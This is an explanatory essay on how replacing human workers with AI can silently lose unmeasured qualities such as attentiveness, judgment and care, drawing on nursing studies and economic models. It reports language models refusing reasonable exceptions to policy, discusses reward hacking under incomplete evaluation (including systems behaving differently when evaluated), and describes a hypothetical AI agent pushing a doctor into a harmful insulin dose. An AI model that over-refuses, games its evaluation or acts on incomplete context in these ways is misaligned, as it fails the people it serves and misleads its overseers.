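# When AI replaces human work and loses qualities nobody measured

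## What a close substitute can leave out

The *doorman fallacy* is the mistake of defining a job by its most visible task, automating that task, and losing whatever else the worker did. The name comes from *Alchemy* (2019), a book by the British advertising executive Rory Sutherland. In his example, a consultant asks what a hotel doorman does, writes down "opens the door", and compares the doorman's wages with the price of an automatic door. Based on that description, the automatic door looks like the clear choice.

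The year before, *Reducing activities to their core misses the point* (Sutherland, 2018) had listed some of what the description leaves out: a doorman recognises guests, keeps the entrance secure, and signals the hotel's status. In a later interview with The Hub, a Canadian publication, Sutherland added that doormen hail taxis and trade gossip with other doormen about guests likely to cause trouble. In that version, the consultants leave satisfied with the saving, but six months later the hotel's room rates have halved and people are sleeping rough in its entrance. Sutherland names no hotel, so the story is an illustration, not evidence. Its most useful detail is that the damage appears months after the saving, in a figure the consultants never looked at.

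The same thing can happen when an AI system takes over work in customer service, medicine or teaching. A *close substitute* is an AI system that does about as well as the person it replaces on the measures in use. *Measured output* is what the organisation counts when it judges the work. Mike Amundsen, who designs AI coaching tools, lists calls answered, tickets closed and customer contacts avoided as the usual entries on a service dashboard. An *unmeasured quality* is something valuable that the person supplied and that no measure in use records. A *silent loss* is a fall in an unmeasured quality while the measured output holds steady or improves. An organisation could often measure the quality if it thought to. Economists have formal models of why organisations tend not to, and of how this affects the work.

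Researchers who forecast the effect of AI on jobs face the consultant's problem on a larger scale. Many of them split each occupation into tasks and rate how many AI could do. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) lists what this calculation omits: relational work, the way one piece of work leads into the next, and tacit knowledge, which workers cannot fully put into words. The ratings are stable for purely physical or purely linguistic work and least stable for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix thinking with physical tasks, which involve a good deal of tacit and relational work. So a job description can be accurate line by line and still be a poor guide to what a replacement must do. How much it misses will vary from job to job, and the method does not measure this.

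### Attentiveness, judgment and care

Many of the qualities a task list misses have names that sound like character traits, which makes them hard to compare with anything software does. They are easier to compare when defined as actions an observer could see someone take or fail to take.

*Attentiveness* is noticing what nobody asked about. Suppose a nurse comes to change a patient's drip. The drip is fine, but the patient, who talked about his garden yesterday, now answers in single words. She comes back twenty minutes later to check on him and adds a line to his record. An observer could count the second visit and the extra line.

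In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four wards to score their worry about each patient on a five-point scale. Across 31,159 patient-shifts, the scores predicted deterioration within 24 hours. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested CONCERN, software that calculates an hourly risk score from patterns in how nurses record their surveillance of a patient, including extra checks and comments. They randomly assigned 74 hospital units either to see the score or to carry on as usual. Over 60,893 hospital stays, patients whose teams saw the score had a 35.6% lower risk of death. They also had a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care, which may reflect staff acting sooner.

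Nurses watched patients in both arms of that trial, so the result measures the value of telling the rest of the team what the nurse had noticed, not the value of having an attentive nurse. Sharing those observations would have helped little if they had carried no information. The result also shows that a quality can leave a written trace and still go unmeasured. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which describes the thinking behind CONCERN, reports that nurses document their concerns throughout the patient record and that colleagues rarely view them.

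*Judgment* means departing from the rule when the case calls for it. Suppose a caller to a bank answers every security question correctly and asks to send her savings to a new account today. The rules allow the transfer, but the call-centre agent can hear someone prompting her, so he holds the payment and rings her back that evening on the number the bank has on file.

Here judgment made the agent stricter than the rule. Judgment can also make people more lenient, and the good experimental evidence is for leniency. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and 13 language models the same ten scenarios. Each scenario stated a simple policy and a breach of it, and the size of the breach varied over six levels. In one, a shop takes back shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Of the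 people who saw that version, 72.7% would process the return, while the models mostly refused.

The answers on smaller and larger breaches are more informative than those on the torn shirt because they show people adjusting to the facts of the case, which is evidence of judgment. When a delivery address lay 0.01 miles outside a shop's delivery area, 59.6% of people approved the order; at 15 miles outside, 90.6% refused it. The models mostly refused whatever the distance. Google's Gemini models were the most flexible of the four families tested, but even they refused significantly more often than people in 48 of the 60 combinations of scenario and breach. These results don't show that the people were right. They were members of the public answering a hypothetical question, and DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that trained staff might keep closer to policy and that a firm may want a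 rigid rule where exceptions bring legal trouble.

*Care* is acting in the person's interest beyond the task. Suppose a pupil who has given up on fractions asks for the answer to question six so he can go outside. Giving it to him would finish the worksheet, but the teacher instead goes back to a question he can do and stays until he has tried the next one himself.

A researcher writing in TIME spent five years observing and interviewing more than 100 people in work such as teaching and counselling. One of them, a teacher in California, recalled that she had stopped speaking at school as a child. One of her teachers took the time to find out why, and learned that her family kept moving house. That teacher showed both attentiveness and care, which often occur together in practice. It is still useful to distinguish them, because a system might be good at spotting a silent child but have no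 way to help.

None of these definitions requires whoever provides the care to feel anything. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that empathy from a machine is fake, and perhaps deceptive, because the machine has no experience to share. Others reply that what matters is whether the recipient feels understood and gets help. Defining care as conduct makes it possible to compare human and machine care without settling that dispute.

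### Errors, announced cuts and the wish for a human

Gediminas Lipnickas, a lecturer in marketing, applied the doorman fallacy to AI in a 2025 article published by Stuff. His cases include an Australian bank that reversed a decision to cut 45 service jobs, Taco Bell's drive-through voice AI, and consumers who say they would rather buy from a company that doesn't use AI. These are different problems that call for different evidence.

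Taco Bell's system made visible mistakes. Customers complained and posted videos of the glitches, and the company began to reconsider. Such errors can be expensive and embarrassing, but people notice them. In a silent loss, the order arrives correct and on time, the ticket closes, and the customer may not know that an experienced employee would have asked one more question.

An announced cut in service differs from an unnoticed loss because customers can weigh it. If a hotel removes its doorman, says so, and lowers its prices, guests can decide whether to accept the change or go elsewhere. When a hotel loses part of its service without noticing, neither side can weigh the loss, because its managers believe the service is unchanged and have nothing to announce.

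People also sometimes want to deal with a human regardless of the quality of the work. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) measured this preference separately from quality in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In their first study, 152 people imagined themselves in painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. For each one, they chose between a deck of replies marked "human" and one marked "AI", then rated the reply they drew. The labels were accurate. Student research assistants had written the human replies, and ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, had generated the others. Participants chose the human deck more often but rated the AI replies higher. The pattern held across four studies, one of which used human replies selected for their quality, including some from trained crisis responders.

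Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether people rate a reply differently when they believe a human wrote it. AI wrote every reply in the nine studies, which had 6,282 participants, but the researchers told some people that a human had written theirs. Those people rated the replies as more empathic and supportive than the others did, so the difference came from what people believed about the source.

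A drop in satisfaction after a company brings in a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the work got worse. Customers may simply dislike knowing that it is a chatbot. Their dislike still matters and may be a good reason to keep staff, but a better chatbot might not remove it. The essay in TIME takes the strongest position, arguing that a human relationship needs a person on both sides, so no improvement in the AI can supply one. That argument is hard to rebut for anyone who values the relationship itself, and examining how the chatbot behaves could not rebut it. An organisation can ask people whether they want a person or a chatbot, and offer a choice.

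### Why a capable system can still fall short

A silent loss sometimes means that the AI isn't good enough yet, but it may also mean that the AI has the ability and doesn't use it by default. After the experiment on exceptions, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues trained two of the models a little further. For GPT-4o they used 50 human answers per scenario, each with its explanation, and the average gap between the model's refusal rate and people's fell from 42.6 percentage points to 15.9. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on plain yes-or-no answers from the 303 participants cut the gap from 37.4 points to 16.2. Training on explanations also brought both models closer to people on scenarios outside their training set. A few dozen examples could hardly have taught GPT-4o common sense from nothing. It could probably already tell a penny from fifteen dollars, but its earlier training had taught it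 to keep to the rule regardless. All 13 models date from mid-2025 or before, so the refusal rates are a poor guide to current systems, but it is still worth checking whether a model can do more than it does by default.

An AI agent may also lack permission to make exceptions, and a stronger model doesn't change that. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes a marking scheme for AI agents in customer service. Under this scheme, an agent commits a violation if it makes an unauthorised exception in response to an emotional appeal, and acts correctly if it refuses a customer's request to cancel a booking when policy forbids cancellation. This is sensible because fraudsters can tell sad stories too, and an agent that yields to one will meet many more. But the honest customer with the torn shirt may also have a sad story. A human agent with some discretion could look into it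 and say yes. An AI agent without discretion has to refuse, however well it understands the case, and the refusal will count as correct under the scheme.

Memory matters in much the same way. Sutherland compares a postman who has walked the same round for years with a delivery firm that sends a different courier each day, none of whom can find the house. An AI system that keeps no record of past conversations has the same limitation as those couriers. It may handle a customer's third call of the week perfectly, but it can't take into account that she has called twice before or that she sounded calmer on Monday.

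Some changes in a patient are noticeable only to someone in the room. Nurses may notice a change in pallor, a small shift in alertness, or blood pressure that recovers slowly after they turn the patient over, before the monitors detect a problem. CONCERN detects none of these signs directly; it relies on what nurses do and write after noticing them. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Sarah Rossetti, who led the trial, said that the system "would not work without" the nurses' input. A hospital that employed fewer bedside nurses because of CONCERN's success would lose some of the data the system depends on.

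Time differs from the other limits because software has plenty of it. Software does not tire, and defenders of AI support count that among its advantages. When an AI system is short of time, it is usually because the operator has limited it. For example, a tutoring program that ends the session at the first correct answer can't help when the pupil gets the next one wrong, but the operator could change that with a setting. Each of these limits has its own remedy: wider discretion with a check on abuse, a record that carries over between conversations, a person or a sensor in the room, or a longer session. An organisation that blames the model for all of them will wait for an upgrade that may not help.

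### What people actually supplied

The examples so far have shown human workers at their best, but workers often can't return to the bedside or sit with the pupil. *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care*, a systematic review, covers five studies that asked nurses which of 13 activities they had left undone on their last shift. Nurses most often left out comforting and talking to patients. The share who reported this ranged from 46% in England to 82% in Germany.

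Emergency departments in Portugal look no better. In 2022, Pragosa, Roque and colleagues put similar questions to nurses whose departments worked much like inpatient wards (*Nursing Practice Environments and Professional and Care-Related Outcomes in Portuguese Emergency Services*, 2026). Only 6.7% had completed all the care their patients needed on the last shift, and the average nurse had missed almost six of the 13 activities. Comfort and conversation were again among the most common omissions, and so was adequate surveillance of patients, a form of attentiveness. Nurses usually still gave medicines and carried out procedures. They volunteered and reported on themselves, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the ordering agrees with the review. A pediatrician quoted in the TIME essay described a similar problem. She said that she doesn't invite patients to open up because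 she has no time, and described talking to them with her hand on the doorknob.

Even experts with time to write may be easier for AI to match than one would expect. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) reports that outside raters judged AI replies more compassionate than those of expert humans. The raters were judging short written messages, which are a small part of what such experts do, but plenty of customer service and patient correspondence takes that form.

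A fair comparison therefore sets the AI system against the service people actually gave on ordinary days with ordinary staffing. If nobody on a ward had time to sit with patients, an AI system that takes over the paperwork cannot take that comfort away, and it might free someone to provide it. Averages can also mislead, because nurses who are short of time still choose whom to sit with. If they choose well, their few conversations go to the patients who need them most, so a baseline should record who received attention as well as how much.

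## Why the missing quality does not show in the figures

Suppose a call-centre agent has ten minutes for each customer. She spends *a* minutes resolving the issue the customer rang about and *b* minutes on everything else, such as asking why the problem keeps coming back or noticing that the customer sounds confused. Let the true value of the call be √a + √b. The square roots mean each extra minute on either part adds less than the minute before. The company tracks only how well agents resolve issues, so its dashboard shows √a.

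The agent splits her ten minutes equally (a = b = 5), so the call is worth 4.47 and the dashboard figure is 2.24. A chatbot that puts five minutes' worth of work into the issue and none into the rest also scores 2.24. To the company, it appears to do the same job in half the time, but the call is worth half as much. A second chatbot that puts all ten minutes into the issue scores 3.16, 41% higher than the agent. This looks like a clear improvement, but the call is also worth 3.16, which is 29% less than hers.

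The size of the loss depends on how much the unmeasured part matters. If the true value were √a + w√b, where w is the weight of the unmeasured part, the second chatbot would produce more value than the agent's equal split whenever w was below about 0.41. The dashboard figure would be the same whatever w was, so the company can't use it to find out whether w is above or below that value.

### Paying for what can be counted

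*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) helps explain why a worker might put all their time into one part of the job. It models an employer who cannot observe effort directly and sees only imperfect signs of some of its results. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance, and the worker divides effort between tasks to get the best balance between pay and the burden of the work. In the version most relevant here, that burden depends only on total effort, so the more time one task takes, the harder a further minute on the other becomes.

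One economic model uses the example of a contractor renovating a house. He divides his time between finishing on schedule, which the homeowner can check, and courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which nobody can measure. In the model, a job done without any of the unmeasured work is worth nothing. If the homeowner offers a bonus for punctuality, the contractor earns extra for time spent on the schedule but not for equally demanding time spent on advice, so he stops giving advice. This happens however small the bonus is. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

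This result depends on strong assumptions. If effort on one task makes the other easier, the case for a bonus is stronger, because rewarding the measured task also improves the unmeasured one. An agent who has to understand a customer's circumstances to fix the problem may also notice the customer's confusion. But if she has to finish within six minutes, the two tasks compete again. The case for a bonus therefore depends on whether the tasks draw on the same limited time, which can differ between two teams with the same job title.

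Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence is indirect but fits the model. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent representatives where individual performance was hard to measure. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no incentive pay, while franchisees running near-identical restaurants kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. The franchisees also owned the long-term value of the business, so they had a reason to look after it.

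### Cutting costs without breaking the contract

The pressure can also fall on whoever runs the service. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny asked when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should pay a contractor. The contract describes a basic service but cannot anticipate every situation. The manager can work on cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or on improving quality. Neither change breaches the contract, and no court could verify the effect on quality.

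Suppose effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) and does d(e) of damage to quality. The best level of effort for society is where c′(e) − d′(e) = 1, so that the saving from one more unit, net of damage, just covers the cost of the effort. A contractor keeps the whole saving and bears none of the damage, so he continues until c′(e) = 1. Because each further unit of effort saves less as the easy cuts run out, he goes further than is best for society. He also does too little to improve quality, since he must bargain with the government to be paid for any improvement and, in the model, gets half the gain.

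Public employees need permission to cut costs or improve quality, and they receive a smaller share of the benefit than a contractor would. As a result, they cut costs too little and usually improve quality less than the contractor does, never more. In the model, contracting out is therefore always cheaper, but quality may be higher or lower. Public provision is clearly better when the damage from cost cuts nearly cancels the savings and either quality improvements matter little or public employees have almost as much reason as contractors to pursue them.

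A company that pays an outside vendor for each issue its chatbot resolves is in much the same position as the government. If the contract specifies only a resolution rate, the vendor could switch to a cheaper model or end conversations sooner without breaching it. Competition can remove the problem, but only if customers buy directly, can judge quality for themselves and can choose among suppliers. Hart and colleagues show that under those conditions, a supplier who cuts quality has to accept a lower price and so bears the damage. They think customers can plausibly judge quality in education, but probably not in health care. Customers often can't judge it when losses are silent either, since they may not know that anything was missing.

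Ambulances in Stockholm County allow an unusually clean comparison, because some are public and some private, and which kind a patient gets is close to random. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms*, found that the private ambulances cost less and did better on response time, which the contracts covered, but did worse on mortality, which is easy to count but was not in the contracts. A patient had a 1.4% higher risk of dying within three years if a private ambulance came, which the researchers estimated at 420 more deaths a year in total. No single crew could have noticed so small a difference among its own patients. The researchers also found signs that the private firms had saved money on the quality of their crews. This is a real case of a service losing quality unnoticed, although it did not involve AI, and one service in one county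 cannot show how often this happens.

### Optimising an incomplete objective

Contractors and ambulance firms have interests of their own, but software with none can produce the same result if it thoroughly pursues an incomplete goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which a person values every attribute but gives an AI agent an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls.

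Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled yet. The chatbot that spends ten minutes on the issue and none on anything else is a small example.

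The theorem does not say that the final state is bad. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, it may even be the best one available, as in the call example when w is small enough. For the harm to grow without limit, two further conditions must hold:

- Any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable. This is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns.
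- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

The call does not meet the second condition. The agent can't spend less than zero minutes on the customer's confusion, so the loss cannot exceed 29%. If an unasked question can cost a customer her savings, the possible loss is much larger.

One of their illustrations also shows how an early trial could mislead. A system that recommends online content affects advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but its objective includes only the first two. As the system optimises, total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it started. An evaluation during the rise would correctly find a gain, but the same optimisation would later cause the decline.

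Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The designer can require the agent to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, but this is hard when nobody has listed them. The designer can also revise the objective at regular intervals as priorities change, but in their model this works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions.

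### Squeezed out, or never asked for

In all three models, the quality disappears because of pressure towards something else. A quality can also disappear without that pressure, because the organisation never asked for it and workers had been providing it anyway.

In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking even without extra pay for it, and more generally that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit. This is why a fixed wage can succeed in their model. An employer who pays one may get a good deal of work that appears in no target, because staff do it out of habit, training or conscience. When software takes over the job, the parts someone wrote down are the easiest to transfer. If a bank never told its agents to listen for a second voice prompting the caller, it has no such instruction to copy into its chatbot.

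The chatbot that spends five minutes on the issue and then stops shows the second kind of loss, in which a quality is missing because nobody asked for it. Nobody is pushing this chatbot to score higher, and it would have time for the rest. The ten-minute chatbot has lost everything else because it was optimised for its score. Timing can help to tell the two kinds of loss apart. A quality that nobody asked for is missing from the first day, while one that optimisation squeezes out may be present at launch and fade as the operator adjusts the system to resolve more issues.

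The two ways of losing a quality also need different remedies. If nobody asked for the quality, a sentence in the instructions may be enough, and adding one is an easy way to check. If the quality appears but then fades as the score rises, the pressure to meet the target is outweighing the instruction, and the operator has to measure the quality or ease that pressure. Human teams can lose qualities in both ways too. For example, a call centre with strict limits on call length may have discouraged its agents' curiosity years before it bought a chatbot.

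### Whether a helpful model fills the gap

The best objection to all this is that modern AI systems already have some aims before anyone gives them a task. Developers train language models on a vast amount of human writing and then train them further to be helpful, so a travel chatbot whose instructions mention only hotels and sights may still warn a customer about visas. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that the objective an agent receives is its only connection to what the person wants. If the objection is right, that assumption doesn't hold for these systems, and a quality won't necessarily be missing just because nobody asked for it.

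Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes the objection precise by adapting Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to trained AI. A number λ between 0 and 1, the *alignment gap*, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the system's behaviour. If a quality has true importance w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the system acts as if its importance were λr + (1 − λ)w. If the evaluation leaves a quality out, r is 0 and only (1 − λ)w remains. Whenever λ is above zero, the system therefore gives unmeasured qualities less effort than it ideally should. Wang and Huang conclude that this distortion is inevitable under any finite evaluation.

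The loss may still be small. In the ten-minute call, with both parts equally important and λ at 0.5, the system maximises √a + 0.5√b, so it spends eight minutes on the issue and two on everything else. The call is worth 4.24, only 5% less than the ideal. With λ at 0.9, the loss is 23%. A system that has learned to give everything else half its true weight avoids most of the damage, because under diminishing returns the first minutes spent on each part are the most valuable.

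An incomplete measure can also hide an improvement over the service people actually give. Suppose a rushed human agent spends nine minutes on the issue and one on the rest. Her calls are worth 4.00 and score 3.00 on the dashboard. The system with λ at 0.5 delivers calls worth 4.24, but they score only 2.83, so the company would see a decline.

Wang and Huang also accept that effort aimed at a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. This reduces the shortfall but removes it only if the two qualities always go together. They suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves when someone is evaluating it with how it behaves when nobody is. They ran no such experiment, so their model describes the problem without estimating its size.

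In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They gave three models from 2024 and early 2025 prompts that each stated half of the requirements for the task, then checked whether the answers also met the other half. For 41.1% of the unstated requirements, at least 98% of the models' answers complied.

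The objection is partly right, but the average hides a large difference between types of requirement. The models reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as avoiding special characters. They reliably met only 22.9% of those that apply in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. Attentiveness, judgment and care mostly belong in the second group, because a worried customer needs something that a calm one doesn't. In two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the models reliably met 25.1% of all unstated requirements.

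The unstated requirements a model meets can also change without notice. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one update in 2024, GPT-4o was 14% less likely to mention customer support information. Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem. The two models tested on this followed a single requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but with 19 requirements in one prompt, GPT-4o followed them 85.0% of the time and the smaller Llama model 79.7%. Stronger models guessed more of the unstated requirements, so current systems probably do better than these figures. A new test is needed to tell whether they have caught up on conditional requirements.

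Reading a few transcripts won't settle it. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many examples a reviewer must read to have a 95% chance of spotting a missing requirement:

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the requirement applies to a given example, the model fails to meet it, and the reviewer notices. If the requirement applies to a fifth of examples, the model fails in half of those, and the reviewer always notices, the reviewer needs 29 examples. If it applies to one example in a hundred and the other rates stay the same, the reviewer needs about 600. In that case, a manager who reads twenty transcripts would probably see nothing wrong.

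A better test is to collect cases that call for the quality, leave it out of the instructions, and compare how often the AI and the existing staff supply it. If the AI supplies it at least as often, and continues to after updates and further tuning, the objection holds for that quality. If the AI supplies it only when told to, the organisation has learned that the instructions need to include it.

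### Where the freed time goes

A second objection is that although the chatbot may leave something out, the people it frees can supply it. If the chatbot does five minutes' worth of work on the issue and the agent spends all ten of her minutes on everything else, the customer gets √5 + √10, or 5.40, which is 21% more than the original 4.47. The agent could spend only five minutes and still match the original. This objection rejects the example's assumption that nobody else supplies what the chatbot leaves out.

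Holmstrom and Milgrom offer some theoretical support for giving software the easily measured work and leaving the rest to people on fixed pay. In their model, an employer who can divide tasks between two workers does better to give one the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other the hard-to-measure ones. But this requires the tasks to be separable, and they doubt that speed and quality in production always are. An agent can hear someone prompting a caller because she is on the line handling the transfer. If a chatbot handles the transfer, she won't hear the prompting, however much free time she has.

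The time AI saves must also go to the unmeasured work. A company that uses all of it to cut staff has none left for that work. One that keeps its staff but judges them on the old measures may just get more of what it already counted. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, observe that an organisation can record large gains from AI if its targets count things AI easily helps produce, such as documents. Producing more documents could take up all the time AI saved.

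Staff who use AI themselves may also spend less effort on checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. In its example, the worker alone succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. By the paper's formula, a worker who handed over the task would succeed 91% of the time if they caught every error and 65% if they checked nothing. Workers who are poor at spotting errors may reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the trouble, even though their employer would prefer them to check. A more accurate AI can make this worse because it gives them less reason to check.

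Keeping the same number of staff doesn't show that the freed time went to better work. The organisation would need to record how staff spent their hours before and after the change, and whether the customers who needed attention received it.

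## Listing what people do before AI takes over their work

A bank's phone agents may listen for someone telling the caller what to say. If nobody at the bank knows they do this, the bank can't ask its chatbot to do the same or test whether it does. Someone first has to write down what the agents do, and the best time is while they are still doing it. A *register of functions* is a written list of what people in a role do, who benefits, and what trace each function leaves.

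A function is something the work achieves for someone, whether or not anyone asked for it. For example, answering the phone is a task, while stopping customers from sending their savings to fraudsters is a function that an agent may perform during several different tasks.

### Why a task list is a poor starting point

The obvious place to start is the job description. Researchers who study AI and work usually use a much larger equivalent, O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), the current release covers 923 occupations and contains 18,796 occupation-task pairs. The most widely cited estimates of AI's reach, calculated in 2023 by a team led by OpenAI researchers, count a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. *AI Exposure Scores* quotes the team's admission that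 some jobs may not divide fully into tasks, and that if most don't, the team's analysis would be largely invalid.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* tries to account for some of what a task list leaves out. A task that seems suitable for AI from its description may depend on physical access, live interaction or responsibility for the result, so the index adds six facts about how people normally do the job, such as how often they talk face to face and how responsible they are for other people's safety. But these facts describe whole occupations. Every task a nurse does gets the same six values, so they can't show which tasks give her the chance to notice something.

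Giving AI the tasks and judging the results is a better test than rating task descriptions. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) turned more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks into written assignments for 41 language models. Experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. This is good evidence about what AI can produce from a well-described job. However, each assignment had to include all the relevant information, and the judges saw only the final answer. This method can't test attentiveness, because whoever wrote the assignment had already noticed what was relevant. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out some aspects of work, including repeated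 exchanges with other people.

A task list still helps an observer decide when to watch. For example, changing a drip is on the list, and it is also when the nurse notices that a talkative patient has gone quiet.

### Watching, asking and comparing

The observer should follow several workers through whole shifts, including nights and weekends, and write down both the planned work and what interrupts it. Interruptions are useful because they are often requests the organisation never planned for, such as a colleague asking whether a form looks right, or a customer who rang about a bill mentioning that her husband has died. For each one, the observer notes who wanted help, what the worker did, and whether any record exists. Workers may be more attentive than usual when watched, so it helps to stay until they get used to it.

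Watching people work matters because skilled people often can't describe their skill well. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, experts often can't name the cues that guide them, and some of their judgments come from things they don't realize they've noticed. The paper lists this among the main obstacles to measuring expertise. An observer can see a nurse turn back at the door even if she can't explain why she did.

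Next, the evaluator asks the people who depend on the work, including colleagues. "What would you miss if she left?" is a better question than "What does she do?", which tends to produce the job description again. Asking for the last time it happened is better still, because the evaluator can check a dated example. Relatives and carers may know things that neither the staff nor the records can supply. In the United Kingdom, a 13-year-old girl died of sepsis after staff failed to act on her family's concerns. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* (2026) recounts how her death led to Martha's Rule, which lets anyone alarmed about a patient, including a family member, call for an urgent clinical review. Relatives can tell an evaluator what they relied on a nurse to notice and what they had to point out themselves.

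Recipients can't report help they never noticed, so the evaluator also needs cases where staff departed from the script. Records make it fairly easy to find refunds outside the policy, unusually long calls, overridden alerts, and skipped doses, but the reasons for them are harder to find. *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026), a talk by the researcher who led the CONCERN trial, gives an example. The protocol is to check a patient's blood sugar, give insulin, and serve a meal. One day the meal is late. The patient's blood sugar is normal, so the nurse holds back the insulin, which could push it dangerously low in someone who hasn't eaten. An hour later there is still no meal, and she gives him crackers. In the third hour the meal arrives, she checks again, finds his blood sugar moving out of range, and gives the insulin.

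The medication record alone would show a dose given two hours late. In Rossetti's next version, a hypothetical one, an AI agent meant to shorten hospital stays spots the missing dose and urges a junior doctor to follow the protocol. The doctor gives the insulin, and the patient's blood sugar falls to a critical level. The agent has the protocol right but lacks one fact, that the meal hasn't come, so it treats the decision to wait as an oversight.

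*The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data* (Rossetti, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally against assuming that care wasn't given because it wasn't recorded. A nurse may have left one patient's chart unfinished because another patient's heart stopped, and the first patient's record won't show why. The evaluator therefore has to ask the person who made the exception, preferably within a few days. Some exceptions will be mistakes or favours to friends, which the organisation may be glad to lose.

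The last source of evidence is what happened when nobody was doing the job. Suppose a clinic's receptionist takes two weeks off and more patients than usual miss their appointments. She may have been calling the forgetful ones. Two weeks is weak evidence, especially in a holiday month such as August, so the clinic should compare several absences with the same weeks in other years. It should also check whether colleagues covered for her, as they often do. They can keep that up for two weeks but perhaps not for a year, so a short absence tends to understate the loss. If a role is never empty, the evaluator can compare people who do the same job differently, as economists have done with teachers.

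The register then lists each function with who benefits from it, the trace it leaves and a possible measure. A trace is a by-product of the work, such as a comment in a file. A measure is a figure that someone has decided to collect. Many functions leave traces that nobody has turned into measures. Nurses' worry is the best-studied example.

### How CONCERN turns charting into a warning

*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies of what makes nurses worry about a patient and reduced 170 descriptions to 37 signs in 10 groups. Some signs are changes in breathing or skin colour. Others would be hard to enter in a chart, such as when the patient doesn't have his normal face, or when the nurse knows that something is wrong but can't say how. Nurses could worry with or without a change in vital signs such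 as pulse and blood pressure.

The review also shows why a register needs more than one method. Studies that analysed emergency calls made by worried nurses missed three of the groups: the patient's own feeling of being unwell, the nurse's impression of how the patient looked, and knowing without a reason. Those came from qualitative studies, many of which interviewed nurses. The qualitative studies missed fever and chills, which appeared in the calls.

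CONCERN, the early warning system from the first section, infers nurses' worry from when and how often they make entries in the patient's record, without asking them directly. Hospitals require a minimum amount of charting, so anything beyond that reflects a decision. In CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, David Albers, one of the developers, gives the example of a white blood cell count taken at two in the morning, where the decision to test at that hour was itself a strong signal.

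*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* describes a version of the software that uses 15 kinds of entry or action. Seven concern whether nurses measured vital signs, and five concern comments they attached to the measurements. The other three are writing a note, giving an as-needed medicine, and withholding a scheduled one. The software counts each kind over the previous 12 hours and distinguishes times when that entry is common from times when it is uncommon. It also searches nurses' notes for 21 topics, such as pain, an abnormal mental state or general concern, and uses the time and date.

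Nurses' comments about oxygen show why listing what people do can work. A nurse may keep turning up a patient's oxygen supply to hold the blood-oxygen reading at a normal level. The patient is getting worse, but a system that checked only the reading would find nothing wrong. Nurses told the developers that they add a comment in these cases to alert the doctors.

The developers trained the model on past hospital stays to recognize patterns of charting that tended to come before a death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, emergency call or transfer to intensive care. It now shows its hourly score as a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name. When the developers compared the model with two standard scores based on vital signs, a red icon predicted an event 48 hours ahead about as well as a high standard score predicted one six hours ahead.

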